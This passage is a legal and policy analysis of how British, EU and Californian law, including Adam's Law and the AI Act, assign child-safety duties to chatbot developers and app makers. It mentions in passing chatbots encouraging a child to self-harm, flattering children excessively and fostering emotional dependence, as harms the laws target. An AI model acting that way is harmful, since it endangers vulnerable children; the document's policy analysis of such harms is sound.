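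Ofcom may still have an indirect way to reach the developer. When a company keeps breaking the law, a court can order businesses that support its service to withdraw. Ofcom usually gives payment firms and advertisers as examples, but the Act's definition of these supporting services is broad enough that an API arguably counts. If so, a court could make a developer cut off an app maker, as OpenAI voluntarily did with FoloToy. The developer would have to obey the order but would have no duty to prevent the harm.

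### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar gap. Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the article, published in July 2025, chatbots built into platforms should not be switched on automatically for minors. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores material for its users and makes it available to the public, and a chatbot that talks to one person does not obviously do that. Like Ofcom, the Commission opened its Grok investigation in January 2026 into the social network X.

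The strictest duties, which include assessing risks to minors, apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the obvious first candidate among chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and that autumn the Commission was assessing whether to designate it. A designation limited to search would leave the same gap as in British law, because many of the replies that worry parents involve no search.

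### Doubts about building on the Act

Some critics think the Online Safety Act is a poor law to extend to chatbots. The internet lawyer Graham Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that the Act's foundations are badly designed, so piecemeal amendments may only bring more complaints and repairs. Lawmakers had large social networks in mind, yet the government estimated that the Act would cover 25,000 UK providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees. Smith also insists that companies must be able to predict what the law requires, which is difficult when the duties are general and a regulator fills in the details.

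Smith does not discuss AI services, but his objection seems to apply even more strongly to them. The definition of an AI service could cover translation tools, photo editors and shops' customer service bots as well as companion chatbots. The government can answer that the power allows exemptions and different rules for different kinds of service, and that the consultation should settle them. The strength of that answer depends on the regulations. A broad exemption for small companies, for example, could exclude many of the companion apps and toy makers that parents worry about.

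Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law whose work helped to shape the Act, did not consider the approach dramatically new but disliked the use of such wide-ranging powers, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. Ministers can now rewrite much of an Act of Parliament through regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but cannot normally amend. The government says technology is moving faster than ever, and a new Act would probably take longer than regulations. That is a fair defence of the power over illegal content, where Parliament settled the aim and limited the scope, but a weaker defence of the power to decide what lawful conversations children may have.

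Woods still supports the Act's basic design, which requires companies to examine the risks in what they build and act on them. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), taken in November, she argued that this approach copes better with new technology, and that replacing it would discourage companies from complying now. She complained that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as age checks and removing illegal posts. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the plans for the Act were first published, told the committee that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take. Ofcom has said that it must consult, gather evidence and hear from companies before it acts, which limits its speed.

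Ofcom told the Lords that platforms have no general duty to look for illegal content proactively. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Act, disputes this and thinks the Act plainly requires platforms to prevent such content. The disagreement matters particularly for chatbots, because a chatbot's reply normally has one reader, who has already read it by the time she complains. Removing a post from a social network after a complaint at least protects the people who have not yet seen it. Duties on chatbots would therefore do little unless they worked before the reply appears, through the model's training, instructions and filters. The government's proposal to make companies assess and reduce the risk of producing illegal content is a move toward duties of this kind.

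The committee also discussed the first evidence on whether the children's duties work. Its chair, Baroness Keeley, said that a recent Ofcom report had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties came into force. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect children by extending the Act, but a comparison over time cannot show what would have happened without the duties. Wright suggested that online harms may be multiplying, in which case unchanged exposure could be a kind of success. Woods said that delays in producing the codes made the Act hard to judge and that enforcement was only beginning. Nine months is also a short time for platforms to redesign their products. The duties concerned services where most harmful material comes from other people, whereas a chatbot company has far more control over what its product writes.

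## The view that the company offering the chatbot should answer

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 requires the company that makes a chatbot available to a child to protect the child from it, regardless of who trained the model. Britain is still deciding which companies its new duties on AI services will apply to.

The main argument for this arrangement is practical. The company offering the chatbot deals directly with the child, so it can end a session after an hour, switch off the chatbot's memory or contact a parent. A developer that only supplies replies through an API cannot easily do this for another company's users. The girl's family also knows which app she used, but may struggle to find out whose model was behind it. Some supporters add a moral argument. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis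 of the bill, quotes the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy as writing that "companies profiting from minors bear responsibility for the harms they cause".

OpenAI also backed the law. Its policy chief, O'Leary (2026), argued in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that the law should make chatbots safer without taking them away from teenagers, because nearly nine in ten of those who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information or similar purposes in a given week. OpenAI had commercial reasons to agree, since it already places users it judges to be under 18 in a restricted version, ChatGPT for Teens, and so was well on the way to complying. O'Leary discusses only ChatGPT, not the apps and toys that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

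### Two bills in 2025

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm.

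SB 243 gave minors extra protection only if the operator knew their age. The operator then had to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

Common Sense Media and the campaign group Tech Oversight first supported SB 243, then opposed it because they thought lawmakers had conceded too much to the industry. The head of Common Sense Media called the bill "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Both groups backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging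 self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or of having sexually explicit conversations with them.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 because he feared it might lead to "a total ban" on minors using chatbots. His fear was reasonable, because general-purpose models can produce so many different replies that testing cannot rule out a dangerous one. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to rule out such replies should not offer its chatbot to children. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

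Three months later Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival ballot initiatives into the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), which would have put the question to California's voters. It defined severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which excluded purely emotional harm. Other child safety groups said the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The sponsors put it on hold, and the legislature took up many of its ideas.

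### What Adam's Law requires

California's SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. It defines an operator as "a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state" and a child as anyone under 18.

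Operators can no longer avoid the rules for minors by not knowing their users' ages. They must either determine each user's age, mainly from a signal sent by the user's device or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that checks ages and excludes under-18s has to do little more than publish how it does so. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had already announced a ban on under-18s, and others may decide that excluding teenagers is cheaper than protecting them.

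Operators that let children use their chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify running no other tests. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

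Several default settings apply to children, and only a parent with a linked account can change them:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into new ones. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may leave this memory on if it has effective guardrails.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour.
- A child can spend no more than two hours a day on all of the operator's companion chatbots together.

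The time limits do not carry over when a child switches from one company's chatbot to another's. The rule on memory is a compromise. A chatbot that remembers a girl's insecurities can deepen her dependence on it, but O'Leary argues that memory also helps OpenAI's systems recognise worrying patterns. The act lets operators keep information they need for a child's safety even when memory is off.

The act also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, discouraging a child from confiding in an adult, simulating romantic interest, flattering the child excessively and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot may not claim to be capable of emotion, so the maker of a plush bear that tells a toddler it loves her could be in breach.

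The list is meant to prevent replies like the one that encouraged the girl to hurt herself. But that reply alone would not prove a violation, because the operator could show that it had tested the chatbot, filtered its replies and still missed one. Compliance with Adam's Law depends on the company's efforts, which is close to the test for negligence, whereas compliance with AB 1064 would have depended on what the chatbot could foreseeably do.

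When a child talks of suicide or self-harm, the operator must refer her to a crisis service. If it decides that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes this as a duty to alert parents, but the law lets operators choose the crisis line instead. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of the conversations must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could be important to a family deciding whether to sue.

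Operators may not sell children's data or use what a child says about herself to target advertising at her. They may show clearly labelled advertisements based on what she asks about during a session.

The duties begin in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The act takes effect, including the duty on age |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings, forbidden behaviours, crisis protocol, limits on data and advertising |
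| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for testing the controls with children and parents, and for the Attorney General's public complaints system |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for large operators' first independent audits |
| 1 January 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in California's chatbot rules for minors. It deletes SB 243's special rules for them, and nothing postpones that deletion beyond 1 January 2027, but the replacements start six months later. From January to June, operators would still need a self-harm protocol for all users, but California's chatbot laws would not require break reminders for children.

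### Penalties and lawsuits

The Attorney General and certain other public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that left the two-hour limit switched off for 10,000 children would face a maximum penalty of $50 million if it was negligent and $150 million if it acted intentionally. A second violation affecting the same children, such as leaving push notifications on, could double those sums.

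These maximums depend on the number of children affected, whereas the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children would be the same under either law. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the Californian maximum would match the British one only if the violation affected 200,000 children.

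The maximum penalty will depend largely on the meaning of "affected", which the act does not define. If a prosecutor can show only that one girl received a harmful reply, the maximum for negligence may be $5,000. A prosecutor would presumably argue that missing safeguards affected every child who used the chatbot.

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue the operator for compensation, legal costs and court orders. They can sue over breaches of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings, usage reminders, notices that the chatbot is an AI, and forbidden behaviours. Claims for emotional harm require serious emotional distress, and claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family cannot sue under the act just because the operator skipped its risk assessment or sold the child's data.

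Earlier drafts would have allowed punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company as well as compensate the family, but the final text does not. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that amendments made on the Friday before the final vote narrowed the situations in which families could sue. The act does not replace other law, so the girl's parents could still bring an ordinary claim for negligence or a defective product.

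### Does a general assistant count?

Whether Adam's Law covers ChatGPT or Gemini depends on what they can do, not on how their makers describe them. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, general-purpose systems "can also be companion chatbots" because many talk in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, also write in *Adam's Law* that the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. The industry group TechNet agreed that the definition covers them and objected to it for that reason.

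The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information". The maker of a homework helper might rely on that last phrase. Its argument would be good if the helper only explained a pupil's textbook, but weak if the helper also chatted with the pupil about her friends and remembered those conversations the next day.

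An operator might also argue that a chatbot with memory switched off cannot sustain a relationship and so is not a companion. If that were accepted, operators could avoid the act's other duties by following one of its own default settings. The argument will probably fail because the definition covers what a system can do. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts uncertainty about general-purpose tools, partly because nobody has settled when repeated use becomes a sustained relationship.

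According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), a federal bill and several state bills instead cover chatbots designed or marketed to simulate a personal or emotional relationship. That test is easier for companies to apply, but it could leave out a general assistant that a lonely child uses as a friend.

### The operator on the four routes

A developer that runs its own chatbot is the operator. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a US non-profit concerned with risks from AI, states this expressly, and the Californian wording has the same effect. OpenAI admits teenagers, so it has the full set of duties. Anthropic does not, so it has only the duties about age, provided it checks ages properly. If the girl got past such a check, her family probably could not sue under Adam's Law, because the duties they would rely on bind only operators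 that allow children. They could still sue under SB 243 if the company had no proper self-harm protocol.

When a child uses an app built on another company's model, the app maker is the operator, and the act does not mention the model's developer. British law treats one entity "alone" as the provider of a service, but California's definition has no such limit. A family could therefore argue that the developer also makes the chatbot available, since its model generates every reply. The developer would respond that it only sells the model to a business, which offers the chatbot. The developer would have the stronger case, because duties such as linking a parent's account assume a direct relationship with the user.

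The app maker is therefore responsible for replies it only partly controls. The ICO raised this concern about data protection law, and the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) raises it about chatbot laws. The app maker must assess risks without any right to see the developer's safety tests, and it may have to repeat the assessment if the developer updates the model and the chatbot's behaviour changes materially.

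Supporters of the act can reply that app makers will demand test results and guarantees from developers, so the duty will reach developers through contracts. That is plausible for a company the size of Snap, but much less so for a small app maker that accepts a developer's standard terms.

A school that gives pupils a general assistant might also count as an operator, because the act exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use but has no matching exemption for schools.

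The exclusion for voice devices may cover some AI toys but not others. LegiScan's *CA SB243* lists the conditions. The device must be a standalone speaker and voice command interface that acts as a voice-activated assistant, and it must neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. A bear sold as a child's best friend fails the last two conditions, but a toy that answers questions about dinosaurs and forgets each conversation might qualify.

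ZwillGen concludes that SB 243's duties apply to any system capable of serving emotional needs, which supports this reading. The ballot measure that OpenAI backed would have excluded voice interfaces and voice assistants in consumer devices without imposing those last two conditions, so makers of AI toys could have used that exclusion much more easily. Under Adam's Law, the maker of a companion toy is an operator. An importer or shop arguably makes the toy available too, but it could not set the time limits or run the crisis protocol.

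If an app runs a modified open-weight model, the operator is the app maker, not the original developer. The act works less well if a teenager downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, because there may be no operator unless a court decides that publishing the model's files amounts to making a chatbot available.

### Audits for the largest companies only

By 2029 large operators must pay for an independent audit of whether they comply with the act and repeat it every two years. They also need one before any major change that their own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. They send a summary to the Attorney General and publish a shorter one. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The act contains two versions of the audit rules, and a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies.

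Until 2032, an operator is exempt from the audit if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. Most companion apps and AI toy makers presumably earn far less. The threshold applies to the operator's revenue, not the developer's, so a start-up's chatbot is exempt even if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT. Snap, whose revenue is in the billions of dollars, would need an audit of My AI.

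The exemption has a sensible purpose. American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told the legislature that audits and annual risk assessments would impose disproportionate costs on them, and a company with ten employees might well close instead of paying. Small operators must still meet the act's other duties and are still subject to its penalties. But audits are the act's only regular outside check, so problems with an exempt company's safeguards may not come to light until someone complains or a child is injured.

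### How other states assign the duty

According to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026), 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Washington and Oregon followed California closely, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot is similar to California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Washington and Oregon add limits on techniques for keeping users engaged, and that people can sue under all three laws.

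Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, covers more companies because it regulates operators of a "conversational artificial intelligence service", whether or not the chatbot can meet social needs. According to Eichen and Leong, any such service open to the public must estimate its users' ages. The law's definition removes much of the uncertainty about whether general assistants are covered, although exemptions may leave some.

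An amendment published by the South Dakota Legislature would exempt an app's developer from liability if the app was not itself a conversational AI service and merely included one that another company had developed. A maths app with a chat feature could qualify, but a companion app could not. Snap might claim the exemption for My AI, and OpenAI might respond that it developed only the model and that Snap developed the service.

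Maryland's SB 827 regulates both how a developer designs a chatbot and how an operator makes it available. It would also treat a chatbot as a product in certain liability claims, according to BillTracker's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), a summary on a legislation tracking site. The site marks the bill as enacted, but neither Maryland nor South Dakota was among the 11 states listed in June.

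Federal law concerns children's data more than the chatbot's replies. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, applies to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or whose operators know that a user is under 13. These services must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, including voice recordings. The commission has also said that a company needs separate consent before giving children's data to another company to train AI. With a parent's consent, a toy maker could therefore send a child's words to the model's developer to get a reply, but it would need separate consent before letting the developer train on them. COPPA sets no standard for the replies, and it does not protect teenagers.

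### Too weak or too strict

Child advocates were divided over Adam's Law. Common Sense Media supported the bill in July 2026, but the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said it would do so only if the bill included parts of a New York bill based on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. The signed act bans simulated romance and claims of a special bond but still lets a chatbot act as a child's friend.

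Some of the bill's provisions became weaker between July and September. The July draft required a risk assessment and an audit every year, gave researchers access to audit data and required the Attorney General to publish annual findings. The final act drops the researcher access and the published findings, and makes audits less frequent. It also requires a new risk assessment only when the operator releases or substantially changes a chatbot, so harm that emerges slowly in a chatbot nobody has updated may go unexamined. Other changes helped children. The draft would have stopped push notifications only at certain hours, whereas the act turns them off by default.

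The strongest reply to the advocates is that Adam's Law, unlike AB 1064, became law. Adam's Law also gives families much more to rely on than SB 243, which had few special protections for minors, and those applied only when the operator knew a user's age.

Trade groups made the opposite complaint. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody can reliably say what would cause severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child", because children differ so much. It also objected that a company could not tell an attempt to "diagnose or treat" a child from an ordinary helpful answer. TechNet argued that the bill duplicated SB 243 and that the state should first find out whether that law worked.

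The legislature addressed several of these objections. It removed SB 243's overlapping rules for minors, dropped punitive damages and let operators reuse similar assessments and audits done under other laws. Companies had called the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies vague, so the legislature replaced it with a ban on praise or flattery disproportionate to the context. The new wording still requires judgement, but the "reasonable measures" standard gives a company that made a serious effort a defence when a single reply goes wrong.

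TechNet's objection to the time limits is harder to answer. A limit of two hours a day makes sense for an app that plays the role of a girlfriend, but the act also applies it to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can raise the limit only by linking an account. If the student's parents cannot or will not do that, the operator must cut her off after two hours, even if she is revising for an exam.

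## The view that duties should begin with the model's developer

Adam's Law makes an app maker responsible for replies that another company's model generates. Some advocates would begin with duties on the company that trained the model. A developer decides what data a model learns from, which replies to reward and what to refuse, and those decisions affect every product built on the model. If a thousand companies build homework helpers, companions and toys on a model that tends to agree with unhappy users, all of their products inherit that tendency. The developer could reduce it once for all of them, but otherwise each company has to discover the problem and work around it with instructions and filters.

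The developer is also better equipped for the work. A toy maker with ten employees is unlikely to have a child psychologist or the time to hold thousands of test conversations, whereas a large developer can hire the psychologist and run the tests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reflect the general point by giving developers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain", because companies that build on a model need to understand it.

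Supporters of this view can build on two texts. The 5Rights Foundation has written a voluntary code for developers about children. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on developers, but those duties do not mention children.

### The Children and AI Design Code

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code*, published in March 2025, is mainly for anyone "designing, adapting, or deploying" an AI system that affects people under 18, in any country or sector. Companies that buy a model can use the code to decide what assurances to demand from the supplier, and the charity hopes that regulators will build on it.

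The code lists five ways a system can affect children, one of which is having data about them in its training data. This covers almost every general-purpose model, because a developer that trains on a large part of the web will collect children's photographs and posts. A developer could not avoid this code, as it might the ICO's, by saying that children never use its API.

The code follows a system through nine stages:

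1. *Preparation.* The company names a senior person who is accountable, sets a budget and assembles a team that includes expertise in child development.
2. *Intentions.* It writes down what the system is for and checks that purpose for risks to children.
3. *Data.* It checks where the data came from and whether it is accurate, balanced and lawful.
4. *Development.* It decides what the system should optimise for and tests the effect on children of different ages.
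5. *Deployment.* Executives read a launch report and decide whether to release the system.
6. *Monitoring.* Staff look for unexpected harm and have a way to override or switch off the system.
7. *Transparency.* The company explains the system and its remaining risks in terms that children can follow.
8. *Reports and redress.* Children can complain, and adults can complain for them without opening an account.
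9. *Retirement.* The company plans how to withdraw a system that no longer meets the code.

The reply that encouraged the ten-year-old girl to hurt herself falls mainly under the fourth stage. A developer would have to consider whether it is appropriate to train a model to please its users when some of them are children, and test how the model responds when a child says she feels worthless. If serious risks remained after changes, the developer would have to delay or cancel the launch.

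The 5Rights Foundation also holds app makers responsible. An app built on a model that fails the code will probably fail too, so an app maker should choose its model partly by the assurances the developer can give. The developer should use its contracts to require customers to follow the code where it can. The precautions a company should take depend on the risk to children, not on the company's size.

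The code's main weakness, besides being voluntary, is that it describes a process but sets no standard for the result, such as how often a model may give a dangerous reply before the company must withhold it from release. Two developers could follow all nine stages in good faith and release models that behave very differently with an unhappy child.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act distinguishes a *model* from an *AI system*, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a companion app. The Act calls the model's developer its provider. The company that builds a system and offers it under its own name is the system's provider, and it can also be the provider of the model.

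Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. When the Commission published the test, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained on that scale, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

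Article 53 applies to all these models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators, who can ask to see it;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

The duty to inform other companies is the most useful one for app makers, which have no such right to information under Adam's Law. But the minimum information the Act requires developers to share covers matters such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, formats and training data. It does not include safety tests, let alone tests of how the model talks to children.

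Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. A developer cannot avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards it has already added. Developers of all these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The Commission expects this work to continue while the models are in use.

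These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these dates. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter applies to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. Meta still has to meet the Act's duties by other means.

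Articles 53 and 55 do not mention children, and the Code of Practice barely does. Its safety chapter requires developers to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Its examples of other risks a developer might identify include child sexual abuse material and harm to public mental health. A developer could follow the chapter conscientiously without testing how its model responds to children.

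A regulator might still try to treat harm to children as a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers foreseeable harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". That is very close to the supporters' argument, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the rights of the child. However, the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Encouraging a child to hurt herself takes no advanced capability, and a small, cheap model may be more likely to do it. A developer could therefore reasonably argue that Article 55 does not cover this harm, even if its model reaches millions of children. The article also does not cover the smaller models that a toy maker might choose, unless the Commission designates them.

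### Where the Act does mention age

The Act's references to age and children are in its rules on systems, so they mostly bind app makers.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans offering or using a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, if it materially distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The distortion can be the system's purpose or its effect, so a regulator need not prove that the company meant to harm anyone. A companion app that exploits a lonely child's attachment to keep her from logging off, and so from sleeping or seeing friends, might meet the test. The European Parliament's explanation of the Act gives the example of voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. A single harmful reply from an otherwise safe chatbot would be harder to bring under the ban, because the regulator would have to show that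 the system exploited the child's age.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the first ban if the system's purpose is to generate abuse material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

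The new ban applies whether or not users can share what they make, so it avoids the gap that stopped Ofcom from investigating Grok's standalone service over illegal images. But the ban relies on an EU definition that concerns visual depictions and live performances, so it does not cover a chatbot that draws a child into a sexual conversation in text.

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act.

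Article 50 requires the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious to an adult but not to a four-year-old with a talking toy bear, and under a recital, companies should take age into account when they intend a system for such users. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect, and they had until 2 December to do so for systems already on the market in August. The girl in the example may have known that she was talking to a machine, in which case the notice would not have helped her.

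The Act sets stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that schools use to mark pupils' work and steer their learning. Article 9 requires their providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. Supporters want this kind of rule for models, but Article 9 does not cover most companion apps or general assistants.

Article 25 divides responsibility for high-risk systems among companies in the supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, becomes its provider. The provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help it needs. The European Union added "AI model" to the list of supplies in 2026, so a model developer now clearly has to make such an agreement. It also made breaches subject to fines. The agreement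 must enable the provider to meet its own duties, which could include the duty to consider children. The maker of a companion app that isn't high-risk has to rely on the Article 53 documentation and whatever else it can negotiate.

The 2026 amendments delayed the high-risk rules, including Articles 9 and 25.

| Rule | Who must comply | Mentions age or children? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, exploiting vulnerabilities | Companies offering or using a system | Yes, age | 2 February 2025 |
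| Article 5, child sexual abuse material | Companies offering or using a system | Yes | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9, risk management | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, under-18s | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 25, supply chain | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | No | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 50, telling users | Providers of systems that talk to people | Only in a recital | 2 August 2026 |
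| Article 53, documentation | Developers | No | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 55, systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced models | No | 2 August 2025 |

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

App makers often train a model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The Act does not specify when this makes the app maker a provider of the model, with a developer's duties. The European Commission says an app maker becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the further training would use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

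Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A toy maker wants its bear to speak in short, cheerful sentences, so it trains the model on 10,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and runs through them three times. That makes 30 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the toy maker's run takes:

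6 × 100 billion × 30 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is about 185,000 times higher. To reach it, the toy maker would need about 5.6 trillion tokens instead of 30 million.

If the toy maker cannot estimate how much computation the developer used, its threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The lower threshold is still more than 1,800 times the toy maker's run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission may revise its approach as fine-tuning runs grow, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

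Computation measures how much training took place, not what the model learned. The same 10,000 conversations could teach the bear to play along whenever a child talks about hurting herself, and the toy maker would still be far below the threshold. The Commission could disregard the threshold, since the formal test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly, but a model that has only become less careful with children may not meet that test.

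Supporters can still draw on the European Commission's reasoning for the threshold, which is partly that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such heavy modification will change the model's systemic risk. This implies, though the guidelines do not say so, that a developer can be expected to foresee the effects of lighter changes. If so, the developer of an advanced model should consider fine-tuning by a toy maker in its own risk assessment.

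### The Act on the four routes

A developer that offers its own chatbot has both sets of duties. It must document the model, assess systemic risks if the model is advanced enough, tell users they are talking to an AI and avoid the banned practices. Since July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, has been solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the model. The girl's family could complain to it, but any fine would go to the EU budget.

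The developer and the app maker have different duties when the app uses the model through an API. Selling access to the model in the EU counts as putting it on the market, so the developer must document the model, while the app maker must follow Articles 5 and 50. National authorities normally supervise the app and the Commission supervises the model. The combination of the model and the app produced the reply that hurt the girl, but neither company has to test how the two behave together with a child unless the app is high-risk or the developer treats harm to children as a systemic risk.

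The same division of duties between manufacturer and developer applies to AI toys, and toy safety law applies as well. The Commission's guidelines also cover a common supply chain, in which a developer sells model access to a manufacturer outside the EU that then sells toys inside it. The developer still counts as the model's provider in the EU unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market. If it has, the toy maker becomes the provider and must provide documentation about a model it did not train. It would struggle to comply, which gives European regulators a reason to act against the toy even if they cannot reach the developer.

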